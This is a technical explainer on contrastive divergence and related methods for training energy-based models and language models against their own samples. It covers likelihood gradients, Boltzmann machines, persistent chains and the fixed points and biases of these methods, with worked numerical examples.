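# Training a model against its own samples: contrastive divergence, self-play fine-tuning and what they converge to

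## What does it mean to train a model against its own samples?

Generative models learn to produce new examples, such as images or sentences, that resemble a collection of real ones. Most of them learn only from the real examples, and each training step raises the probability that the model gives to an example from the collection. A smaller family of methods also uses samples that the model generates while it trains. Each update raises the probability of the real examples (the positive samples) and lowers the probability of the generated ones (the self-generated negatives). Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, does this for energy-based models, and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does it for language models.

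A simple argument makes these methods attractive. While the model differs from the data, the negatives differ from the positives, so the update has something to correct. Once the model's samples have the same distribution as the data, raising the positives and lowering the negatives should cancel out, and training should stop. Part of this argument is a theorem, but part holds only under conditions that practical systems rarely meet. For language models, the simplest version of the method also adds nothing to ordinary training.

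### Probability models and likelihood

A probability model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to every possible input $x$, and training adjusts $\theta$. The inputs may be images or sentences, but three states, A, B and C, are enough to show the mathematics. The training examples come from a different distribution, the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, which the trainer knows only through these examples.

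Suppose ten draws contain A six times, B three times and C once. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 assigns that exact sequence of draws a probability of about 1.9 in a million. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 assigns it about 126 in a million, 66 times as much. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In practice, people maximise the average logarithm of the draws' probabilities, because a product of thousands of small numbers is too small for a computer to handle reliably.

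The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence for the poorer model above is 0.42, which is the natural logarithm of 66, divided by the ten draws. It measures how much lower the log-probability per observation is, on average, under the model than under the true distribution. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.54, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, show that maximising the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising this divergence, because the two differ only in sign and by a term that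 does not depend on the parameters.

### Energy-based models and the likelihood gradient

An energy-based model gives each input a score, the energy $E_\theta(x)$, and turns scores into probabilities by

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{x} e^{-E_\theta(x)}$$

Low energy means high probability. The normalising constant $Z_\theta$, also called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. With energies 0, 0 and −0.69 for A, B and C, the exponentials of the negated energies are 1, 1 and 2, so $Z_\theta$ is 4 and the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. These models are attractive because almost any neural network can serve as the energy. But $Z_\theta$ is hard to compute. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it is a sum of about $10^{236}$ terms.

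Training needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter. The log-probability of an input is $-E_\theta(x)-\log Z_\theta$. The energy term is easy to differentiate. For the other term, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_x e^{-E_\theta(x)}\bigl(-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

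because $e^{-E_\theta(x)}/Z_\theta$ is the model's own probability for $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}$ stands for an average over samples from the model. Averaging the whole expression over the data then gives the likelihood gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

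A step along this gradient lowers the energy of real examples (the positive part) and raises the energy of the model's own samples (the negative part). Without the negative part, training could lower the energy everywhere and learn nothing. *Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2017) calls this procedure "analysis by synthesis", because it generates samples, compares them with real examples and adjusts the model.

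In the three-state model each state can have its own energy as a parameter. The gradient for a state's energy is then simply the model's probability for the state minus the data's. One step of size 1 has this effect:

| State | Data probability | Model probability | Energy | Change in energy | Model probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
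| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.69 | +0.40 | 0.35 |

The KL divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.19. The positive part of the update lowers state A's energy by 0.60, and the negative part raises it by 0.25. Negatives are whatever the model generates, so the negative part raises the energy of even a good example whenever the model produces it. When the model matches the data, both parts continue at full strength and cancel, though with small random batches they cancel only on average.

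Song and Kingma point out that even a single sample from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the negative part. Drawing that sample is hard because an energy-based model offers no direct way to do it, so practitioners run a Markov chain sampler, which reaches approximate samples by many small random moves. Contrastive divergence stops the sampler early.

### Origins in the 1980s

Training a network against its own outputs first appeared as a way to repair faulty memories. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) studied a network of two-state neurons that stores patterns as low-energy states. Storing several patterns also creates spurious memories, which are stable states that don't match any stored pattern. To counter this, they started the network from a random state, let it settle, and then applied the learning rule to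 the resulting state with the sign reversed and the size greatly reduced. In a network of 32 neurons with five stored patterns, this raised the energy of the states the network reached most easily. The easiest stored memory to reach was about three times as accessible as the hardest before unlearning, and 1.4 times as accessible afterward. The spurious memories also became harder to reach.

Too much unlearning, however, also destroyed the real memories. The procedure ran after learning had finished, so nothing reinforced the stored patterns to counteract the unlearning, and it had no natural stopping point.

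The Boltzmann machine has that counterweight. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, describe a network of on–off units joined by symmetric weights. Some units are visible and carry the data, and others are hidden and help represent regularities among the visible ones. Learning alternates between two phases. In the clamped phase, the trainer fixes the visible units to a training pattern, lets the rest of the network settle, and records $p_{ij}$, how often units $i$ and $j$ are on together. In the free-running phase, the network generates its own patterns, and the trainer records the same statistic, $p'_{ij}$. The weight between the two units then changes in proportion to $p_{ij}-p'_{ij}$. This is the likelihood gradient again. If $s_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is on and 0 otherwise, the energy contains the term $-w_{ij}s_is_j$, and its slope with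 respect to the weight $w_{ij}$ is $-s_is_j$. Ackley and colleagues derive the rule by gradient descent on a quantity they call G, which is the KL divergence.

### Why a normalised model does not need negatives

Most language models are autoregressive. They break a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a probability conditional on those before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities. At every position the model normalises over its vocabulary, an easily computed sum of perhaps a hundred thousand terms, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat such a model as a special energy-based model. Its energy is the sum of the negative logarithms of the conditional probabilities, and its normalising constant is 1 whatever the parameters.

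That constant settles what happens to the negative part. If $Z_\theta$ is always 1, its logarithm has no slope, and the average over the model's own samples must be zero. The same result follows directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

We can check this on the three-state model, since its normalising constant is easy to compute. The log-probability of A has slope −0.75 with respect to the energy of A, and the log-probabilities of B and C each have slope 0.25. Averaging these slopes with the model's probabilities gives 0.25 × (−0.75) + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, which is zero. Averaging them with the data's probabilities gives 0.6 × (−0.75) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.35, which matches the change in the table, so the positive samples alone give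 the full likelihood gradient.

The lowering still happens, but inside the normalisation, where raising the probability of one token necessarily takes probability from the others. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to maximise the likelihood of demonstration responses, therefore follows the likelihood gradient without generating any samples. Also subtracting the log-probability gradient of fresh samples drawn from the current model would add only noise, because that term averages to zero however badly the model fits the data.

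Negatives can still change the training of a language model, but only if the identity doesn't apply. The negatives can come from another distribution, such as an older copy of the model, or some samples can have more weight than others. Dai and Du use the same identity to show that a constant weight makes no difference on average. SPIN relies on departures of this kind, so any advantage it has over SFT has to come from them. The likelihood gradient alone is no reason to expect an advantage.

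### Three claims about where training stops

A fixed point is a setting of the model that the training update leaves unchanged. It is stable if training returns to it after a small disturbance. A distribution is realisable if some setting of the model's parameters represents it exactly. The argument that training stops when the model matches the data combines three claims: that $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point, that it is the only one, and that training reaches it. These claims need different assumptions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

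The easiest claim to establish is that $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point. If the model matches the data and the negatives are exact samples from it, both terms in the likelihood gradient average the same quantity over the same distribution, so they cancel. But this requires a model that can represent the data distribution exactly, and often it can't. A Boltzmann machine with twenty visible units and no hidden ones has only 210 weights and biases to fit the probabilities of 1,048,576 patterns. Ackley and colleagues conclude that a perfect model is generally impossible unless the number of hidden units is exponentially large. Patterns that never occur are also a problem, because giving one zero probability requires infinite energy and hence infinite weights. Ackley and colleagues avoided this by adding a little noise to the training patterns.

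Training on a distribution the network cannot represent can converge to a wrong model. For example, a network might have three visible units and no hidden units, and its data might consist of the four patterns with an even number of units on, all equally common. In these data, each unit is on half the time, and each pair is on together a quarter of the time. A network with all its weights at zero has the same statistics, but it produces all eight possible patterns equally often. The learning rule compares only these statistics, so it leaves the weights at zero, and the network keeps giving half its probability to patterns that never occur in the data. Ackley and colleagues prescribe adding one hidden unit for a regularity of this kind.

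A finite training set also complicates the claim, because the update averages over the training examples rather than the distribution they came from. For an unrestricted model, the fixed point is therefore the training set. Pham (2026) notes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that such a model, trained by maximum likelihood, would put all its probability on the training examples and generate nothing else.

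Whether $p_{\text{data}}$ is the only fixed point depends on how the parameters enter the energy. When every state has its own energy, as in the table, the update is zero only if the model and data distributions agree. (Adding the same constant to every energy changes the parameters but not the distribution, so only the distribution can be unique.) Other models can have additional fixed points, even when they can represent the data distribution exactly. Suppose a three-state model has one parameter $\theta$, with energy $-\theta^2$ for A and zero for B and C, and the data probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A value of $\theta$ near 1.05 fits them perfectly. At $\theta=0$, however, the derivative of every energy with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so the update is also zero, even though the model gives each state probability one third. This fixed point is unstable, so small-step training moves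 away from it after the slightest disturbance.

Some false fixed points are stable. Ackley and colleagues report that for Boltzmann machines without hidden units, the KL divergence has no poor local minima where downhill steps could get stuck. With hidden units it can have poor local minima, and their experiments found some. In one task, the network had to link two groups of eight visible units through three hidden units, so it needed a different three-bit code for each of eight patterns. It found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, but in the other four it still had only seven after 4,000 learning cycles. The seven-code solutions are local minima, almost as good as the full solution and far more numerous. On a smaller version with four patterns and two hidden units, the network succeeded in all 250 tests, with a median of 110 cycles and a maximum of 1,810.

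Training may not reach even a unique fixed point, because stability depends on the size of the update. In the table's three-state model, exact updates shrink a small deviation from the match as long as the step size is below about 4.9. With larger steps, they overshoot by more each time and drive the model away, even though the fixed point is the same. Ackley and colleagues met a harder version of this problem when the KL divergence formed a ravine with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Steps large enough to make progress along the floor made the weights oscillate ever more widely between the sides. They instead changed each weight by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of the difference between the two phases.

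## How does contrastive divergence work?

### The cost of exact negatives

The negative samples for the likelihood gradient come from a Markov chain, which makes random moves that favour low energy. After enough moves, the chain visits each state in proportion to its probability under the model. Osindero (2004) points out in *Contrastive Topographic Models* that this can take a very large number of moves, and that it is hard to tell how many are enough. Every update changes the model, so this process has to be repeated throughout training.

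Exact samples would also give noisy gradient estimates. Hinton (2002) explains in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* that these samples come from all over the model's distribution, so the variance of the estimates can obscure the true gradient. The variance also depends on the parameters, which drives training away from high-variance settings even where the average gradient is zero. Hinton compares this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which gathers in the places that stay still.

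### The algorithm

Hinton's shortcut is to start the sampler at the training data and stop it after a few steps. One update of contrastive divergence with $k$ steps (CD-$k$) goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of positive samples from the training data.
2. Start a sampler at each positive sample and run it for $k$ steps under the current model. Keep only the end point, which is the self-generated negative.
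3. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to the parameters, at the positives and at the negatives.
4. Move the parameters in proportion to the average gradient at the negatives minus the average gradient at the positives. This lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the end points.

Contrastive divergence changes the likelihood gradient only by replacing $p_\theta$ with $p_k$, the distribution of the end points. As $k$ grows, $p_k$ approaches $p_\theta$ and the update approaches the exact one. In practice $k$ is often 1, which Osindero treats as the default.

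The justification is that a sampler for a perfect model would leave the data distribution unchanged. Any drift away from the data in the chains' first few steps therefore already shows how the model is wrong, and the update counteracts it. Starting at the data also reduces noise. Each negative begins as a copy of a positive and usually still resembles it, so much of the random variation cancels in the subtraction. Hinton compares this to matched pairs in a clinical trial.

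His main example is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between visible and hidden units, and none within either group. Given the visible units, the hidden units are independent of one another, so the sampler can draw them all at once, and the same holds in the other direction. One full step draws the hidden units from a training image and then draws a new image, the reconstruction, from the hidden units. The weight between visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$ then changes in proportion to

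$$\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages. This is the Boltzmann machine rule with the free-running phase cut to a single step. Hinton trained such a network, with 500 hidden units, on 8,000 images of handwritten digits in ten hours on a 500 MHz workstation. In a separate test, he trained models for each digit and used their scores to classify new images. The error rate was 1.1%, against 5.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, though he chose the network sizes using the test images, which flatters the result.

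### A CD-1 update by hand

The three-state model from the previous section shows how far the shortcut departs from the exact gradient. The data probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A sampler for this model picks one of the three states at random. If the model gives that state at least as much probability as the current one, the sampler moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the picked state's probability divided by the current state's. From A or B, it goes to each of the three states with probability 1/3. From C, it goes to A or B with probability 1/6 each, because C is twice as probable as either, and stays at C with probability 2/3.

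After one step from the data, the chance of being at A is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.317. The other entries are calculated the same way. With a step size of 1, the energy change for each state is the probability of a negative there minus the probability of a positive.

| State | Data | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Model | Energy change, CD-1 | Energy change, CD-2 | Energy change, exact |
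|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 0.250 | −0.283 | −0.328 | −0.350 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 0.250 | +0.017 | −0.028 | −0.050 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.456 | 0.500 | +0.267 | +0.356 | +0.400 |

CD-1 makes the large corrections in the right direction, but they are too small because one step moves the chains only part of the way from the data distribution to the model distribution. The model gives B too little probability, so B's energy should fall, but CD-1 raises it because so many chains that start at A land on B in their first step. CD-2, which runs a second step, lowers it. The KL divergence from the data to the model, 0.42 before the update, falls to 0.24 with CD-1, 0.20 with CD-2 and 0.19 with the exact gradient.

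These figures are averages over all possible chains, but a real batch contains individual chains. A chain that starts at A and ends at C lowers the energy of A and raises the energy of C by the same amount. A chain that starts at A and stays there changes nothing.

### The objective and its missing term

Hinton derived the update from an objective, the contrastive divergence itself:

$$\mathrm{CD}_k=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

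A sampler step never increases the KL divergence between a distribution and the model's distribution, so the objective is never negative. If the sampler can go from any state to any other in one step, the objective is zero only when the model matches the data.

Its advantage is that the normalising constant disappears. Substituting $\log p_\theta(x)=-E_\theta(x)-\log Z_\theta$ into both divergences gives

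$$\mathrm{CD}_k=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[E_\theta(x)]+\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\sum_x p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

because each divergence contains one $\log Z_\theta$ and the two cancel. The parameters enter what remains in two ways. They set the energies, and they also set $p_k$, because the sampler uses the energies to decide where to move. The product rule therefore gives three terms:

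$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CD}_k=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)]-\sum_x \nabla_\theta p_k(x)\,\bigl[E_\theta(x)+\log p_k(x)\bigr]$$

The CD-$k$ update moves the parameters against the first two terms. The third term accounts for how the end points change with the parameters. It is hard to compute because it requires the derivative of the whole sampling procedure, and the standard update drops it.

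The third term is small in the three-state example. Raising the energy of C makes chains leave C more readily, which changes $p_1$. The first two terms give a slope of −0.267 for the energy of C, and the third adds −0.018. The full gradient would raise C's energy by 0.285 instead of 0.267, about 7% more.

Hinton found the same pattern in restricted Boltzmann machines small enough for exact calculation. He applied one CD-1 update to each of 100,000 networks with eight visible units, four hidden units, random weights and random data, and the objective almost always improved. In 100 slightly larger networks, the neglected change in the end points nearly always improved it further. The likelihood, a separate measure, fell in two of 1,000 networks. Hinton concluded that the change in the end points was safe to ignore, but he tested only single updates to small random networks.

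### Du and colleagues on the missing term

Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, concluded instead that the missing part of the gradient was too large to neglect in deep networks that model images. Their sampler is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image a small distance towards lower energy and adds a little random noise. They trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and compared the size of the usual gradient with that of their estimate of the missing part. The ratio stayed roughly constant throughout training.

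To estimate it, they add a second loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_\theta)$, and differentiate it only through the samples, holding the energy function itself fixed. This loss has two parts:

- **The average energy of the samples.** Each Langevin step is a differentiable function of the parameters, so the gradient can pass through the sampler. Du and colleagues use only the last step. On a set of handwritten digits, going through every step took more than three times as long and gave slightly worse images.
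- **The entropy of the samples, meaning how widely they spread.** The estimate comes from each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. The method is inaccurate for data with as many dimensions as images, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, but they need it only to stop the samples from collapsing onto one another.

Without the extra loss, the energies of real and generated images soon diverged during training. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, prevented this but no longer worked once the network included self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image. With the extra loss, training stayed stable even with self-attention and without spectral normalisation.

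The extra loss also improved image quality, which Du and colleagues measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are better. With their other improvements already in place, the distance was 53.8 without the extra loss, 32.7 with only its energy part and 25.1 with both parts. Some of this gain came from longer training, which the improved stability allowed. The extra loss added about 20% to the computation when the sampler took 60 steps.

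However, the extra loss has the opposite sign to the term that Hinton dropped. Hinton's objective subtracts $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_\theta)$, so its full gradient favours end points that stay far from the model's distribution. Du and colleagues add the same divergence, which pulls the end points towards the model. The discrepancy arises in their appendix, where the energy gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ has a minus sign instead of a plus.

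The reversal may well explain why the loss helps. Hinton warned that a very slow sampler can make his objective small even when the model is poor, because the samples barely move from the data. Du and colleagues observed a related failure, in which the usual update produced energy functions that were hard to sample from, and their loss penalises such functions. The experiments therefore show that the sampler's dependence on the parameters matters in deep networks, but the improvement came from a new penalty rather than from following the original objective more closely.

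### Persistent contrastive divergence

Du and colleagues also departed from CD-$k$ in where they started their chains. Most began from a stored sample that an earlier update had produced, an idea that goes back to persistent contrastive divergence, which Tijmen Tieleman introduced in 2008. CD-$k$ throws away its chains after each update and returns to the data, whereas the persistent version lets them continue:

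1. Before training, create a set of chains and give each a starting state.
2. At each update, draw a batch of positive samples from the data.
3. Run every chain for $k$ more steps under the current model, from the state where it last stopped.
4. Use the new states as negatives, update the parameters and store the states for the next update.

An update takes about as much computation as in CD-$k$, but storing the chains' states requires extra memory. The method relies on the model changing slowly. If the chains roughly follow the model's distribution before a small update, they are still close to the new distribution afterwards, and a few steps can correct the remaining mismatch.

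Suppose the chains in the three-state example already follow the old model when an exact update changes the model's probabilities to 0.37, 0.28 and 0.35. One more step brings the chains to 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. A chain that restarts at the data would reach 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, which is further from the new model. The advantage of persistent chains can grow over many updates, since they can travel far from the data and reach regions that short chains never do.

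However, persistent training doesn't pair its negatives with the positives in the same batch, so their random differences no longer cancel and the updates are noisier. It also limits the learning rate, because after a large update the chains still reflect the old model. Successive negatives from the same chain are similar, and a chain stuck in a low-energy region keeps producing negatives from there.

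The choice of sampler matters in persistent training. *Training Discrete Energy-Based Models with Energy Discrepancy* (Schröder, Ou and colleagues, 2023) lists published results for this method on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better) was 117 with ordinary Gibbs sampling, which redraws variables given the values of the others, and 80 with a sampler that uses the energy's gradient to choose which pixels to change.

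### A sequence of different losses

CD-$k$ drops part of its objective's gradient, so the objective alone cannot explain what the update does. *Energy Discrepancies* (Schröder, Ou, Lim and colleagues, 2023) offers another reading. It starts from a random perturbation $q$ that turns each state into another, for example by adding noise. Applying the same perturbation to the data and to samples from the model blurs both distributions and generally makes them harder to tell apart. The loss is the resulting fall in KL divergence:

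$$\mathcal{L}_q(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,q\,p_\theta)$$

Here $q\,p$ is the distribution that results from perturbing samples of $p$. The normalising constant cancels again. For a fixed perturbation, the paper proves that this loss is convex in the energy function and has a single minimum, where the model matches the data. The proof assumes that the data distribution gives every state nonzero probability and that the model can represent it. The perturbation must also lose enough information that any two states are linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can produce the same perturbed result.

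Contrastive divergence is the case where the perturbation is one step of the current model's sampler. This step leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so $q\,p_\theta = p_\theta$ and the loss has the same value as Hinton's objective. Holding the perturbation fixed while differentiating then gives a gradient that points towards the right minimum. But each update changes the model, and with it the sampler, the perturbation and the loss, so training follows a sequence of losses, each minimised by the data distribution.

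The paper presents this as an explanation of CD-1, but its formula for the gradient fits CD-2 better. Producing a negative for the exact gradient involves perturbing a data point, then sampling a point that could have produced the result, with candidates weighted by their probability under the model. If the sampler satisfies detailed balance, meaning that moves from $x$ to $y$ are as frequent as moves from $y$ to $x$ under the model's distribution, the second draw is another sampler step. Each negative is then two sampler steps from the data, and the energy changes are those in the CD-2 column of the table.

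The paper derives CD-1 by simplifying the loss before differentiating it, using an equality that holds only at the current parameters. The simplified loss is the average energy of the data minus the average energy of a fixed set of negatives. It usually has no minimum, because training could keep widening the gap between the two averages forever. The guarantee about the minimum therefore applies to CD-2, which CD-1 only approximates.

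Detailed balance also excludes some common samplers. Langevin dynamics with a finite step size, as Du and colleagues use it, does not satisfy the condition exactly. *Energy Discrepancies* recommends adding a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that detailed balance holds. Even then, the loss changes with every update, and a step that lowers one loss may not lower the next. Therefore, even if each loss has the correct minimum, that does not determine where training converges.

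## Where does contrastive divergence come to rest?

CD-$k$ leaves the model unchanged, on average, when the energy gradient has the same average over the positives as over the negatives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

Maximum likelihood has the same condition with $p_\theta$ in place of $p_k$. Both conditions hold when the model matches the data, but if no parameter setting gives a match, the two methods usually converge to different parameters.

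### When the model can represent the data

If some setting of the parameters gives $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$, the sampler at that setting leaves the data distribution unchanged. Then $p_k=p_{\text{data}}$ for any number of steps and the update is zero, as in Hinton's justification for starting the chains at the data.

This fixed point is also stable if the updates are small and the sampler moves well enough. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ whose correct value is $\theta^*$, and write $g(x)$ for $-\partial E_\theta(x)/\partial\theta$. Close to $\theta^*$, the average CD-$k$ update is proportional to

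$$(\theta^*-\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\,(1-\rho_k)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ is the variance of $g$ under the model. The symbol $\rho_k$ stands for the correlation between the value of $g$ at the start of a chain and its value $k$ steps later, for chains that start from the model's distribution. The likelihood gradient is the same expression without the last factor. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so near the correct value CD-$k$ never points the wrong way, although a slow sampler makes the update small. The same reasoning works for several parameters.

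When $\rho_k$ equals 1, the update vanishes. For example, consider points on a plane with energy $\theta(x^2+y^2)/2$, where $\theta$ controls how tightly the points cluster around the origin. A sampler could alternate between rotating a point by a random angle and redrawing its distance from the origin. The two moves together give an exact sample from the model, but CD-1 stops after the rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged. The positives and negatives then have the same average squared distance for any $\theta$, so every value of $\theta$ is a fixed point and training never changes it.

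Even with a good sampler, contrastive divergence can have fixed points other than $p_{\text{data}}$. If every state has its own energy, the update is zero only when $p_k=p_{\text{data}}$. If the sampler also has a single stationary distribution, the model must then match the data. Other models can have false fixed points, as they can under maximum likelihood. The earlier example, in which one state has energy $-\theta^2$, still has a false fixed point at $\theta=0$, whatever negative samples are used.

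### When the model cannot represent the data

*On Contrastive Divergence Learning* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, 2005) points out that real data are nearly always more complicated than a tractable model, and proves that contrastive divergence and maximum likelihood have different fixed points for almost every data distribution. Its smallest example is a Boltzmann machine with two visible units, no hidden units and one weight $w$. The energy is $-w$ when both units are on and zero otherwise, so the model always gives the other three patterns equal probabilities. The sampler redraws the first unit given the second, then the second given the first.

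Suppose both units are off in half the data and on in the other half. The model cannot represent this distribution, because it gives "both off" the same probability as each state with only one unit on. Maximum likelihood gives "both on" its correct probability of 0.5, which requires $w=\log 3$, or about 1.10.

At that weight, a unit whose neighbour is on comes on with probability 0.75, and a unit whose neighbour is off comes on with probability 0.5. A chain that starts with both units off therefore ends with both on with probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. A chain that starts with both on ends that way with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. Averaging the two gives 0.469, which is less than the 0.5 in the data, so CD-1 raises the weight further. The places where each method comes to rest are as follows:

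| Negatives | Weight | Probability of both on | KL divergence from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact samples | 1.099 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| CD-1 (one sweep over both units) | 1.270 | 0.543 | 0.553 |
| CD-2 (two sweeps) | 1.107 | 0.502 | 0.549 |

Training with CD-1 from a weight of zero, where the divergence is 0.693, passes through the best model, so the likelihood rises and then falls slightly. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton saw a similar small rise in the divergence at the end of one of their learning curves.

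They also worked out which data avoid the bias in this machine. For the methods to agree, both units must be on together equally often in the data and the model, and one sweep must leave that frequency unchanged. The sweep begins by overwriting the first unit, so its result depends only on how often the second unit is on in the data. Most distributions that meet the first requirement therefore fail the second. The exceptions are data in which the units are never on together, data in which they are on together exactly a quarter of the time, and data in which $3p_{01}+p_{11}=1$, where $p_{01}$ is how often only the second unit is on and $p_{11}$ is how often both are. The last group includes every distribution the model can represent. Each group lies in a plane within the three-dimensional space of distributions over four patterns, so a distribution picked at random has probability zero of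 belonging to any of them.

In practice, the size of the bias matters more than its existence. To measure it, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton used machines small enough that they could compute every distribution exactly, without sampling noise. They drew 10,000 random data distributions for the two-unit machine and trained it on each with both contrastive divergence and maximum likelihood. The divergence between the two resulting models was almost always less than 5% of the divergence between the maximum-likelihood model and the data. Machines with up to ten visible units behaved similarly.

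Random distributions are easier than real data, though. The bias was largest for distributions that give some patterns almost no probability. Real data often have this property, since most possible images never occur, but randomly drawn distributions over many patterns rarely do. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton still judged the bias small for such data, based on their experiments with small machines.

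Adding hidden units creates more resting points. In one experiment with six visible and four hidden units and data concentrated on four patterns, training from 60 random starts led to 27 resting points for maximum likelihood and 28 for CD-1. Most of these came in pairs, and switching methods at one point in a pair led training to the other. The CD-1 point in a pair fitted the data no better than its partner and usually only a little worse, and the starting weights mattered far more than the method.

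On 3-by-3-pixel patches of handwritten digits, CD-1 had several resting points with different amounts of bias, while maximum likelihood had only one. After 10,000 updates of CD-1, 1,000 exact updates brought every run to the maximum likelihood solution. Assuming that an exact update takes 20 times as much computation as a CD-1 update, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton estimated that this combination needed about a tenth of the computation of exact training throughout.

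### How the sampler changes the bias

David MacKay's *Failures of the one-step learning algorithm* (2001) had already given examples in which CD-1 misses the maximum likelihood solution. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton remark that these examples relied on unusual sampling operators. But CD-1 can also fail badly with an ordinary sampler, even in the two-unit machine.

The sweep in the table redraws both units. Random scan, another common form of Gibbs sampling, redraws only one randomly chosen unit at each step. One such step from "both off" can turn on at most one unit, so it can't reach "both on", but a step from "both on" may leave that state. With the half-and-half data, the negatives therefore have both units on less often than the positives do, and CD-1 keeps raising the weight forever. The model's probability for "both on" approaches 1, its probability for "both off" approaches zero, and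 the KL divergence from the data grows without limit. With two random-scan steps, training comes to rest at a weight of 1.74 and a divergence of 0.600.

The failure also occurs when all four states appear in the data. If 5% of the examples show only the first unit on, 5% show only the second, and the rest are split equally between "both on" and "both off", CD-1 with random scan settles at a weight of 2.20. The model then gives "both on" a probability of 0.75, although its frequency in the data is 0.45. Training makes the model worse, raising the divergence from 0.368 at the initial weight of zero to 0.478, whereas maximum likelihood lowers it to 0.274.

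This version of CD-1 follows a different objective, the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each unit's probability given all the others. *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reviews a result by Aapo Hyvärinen that, for Boltzmann machines without hidden units, the average CD-1 update with random scan points along the gradient of the pseudo-likelihood. In the half-and-half data, a unit is always on when its neighbour is on, and only an infinite weight can reproduce that. The pseudo-likelihood scores each unit separately, so it does not penalise the model for generating "both on" too often.

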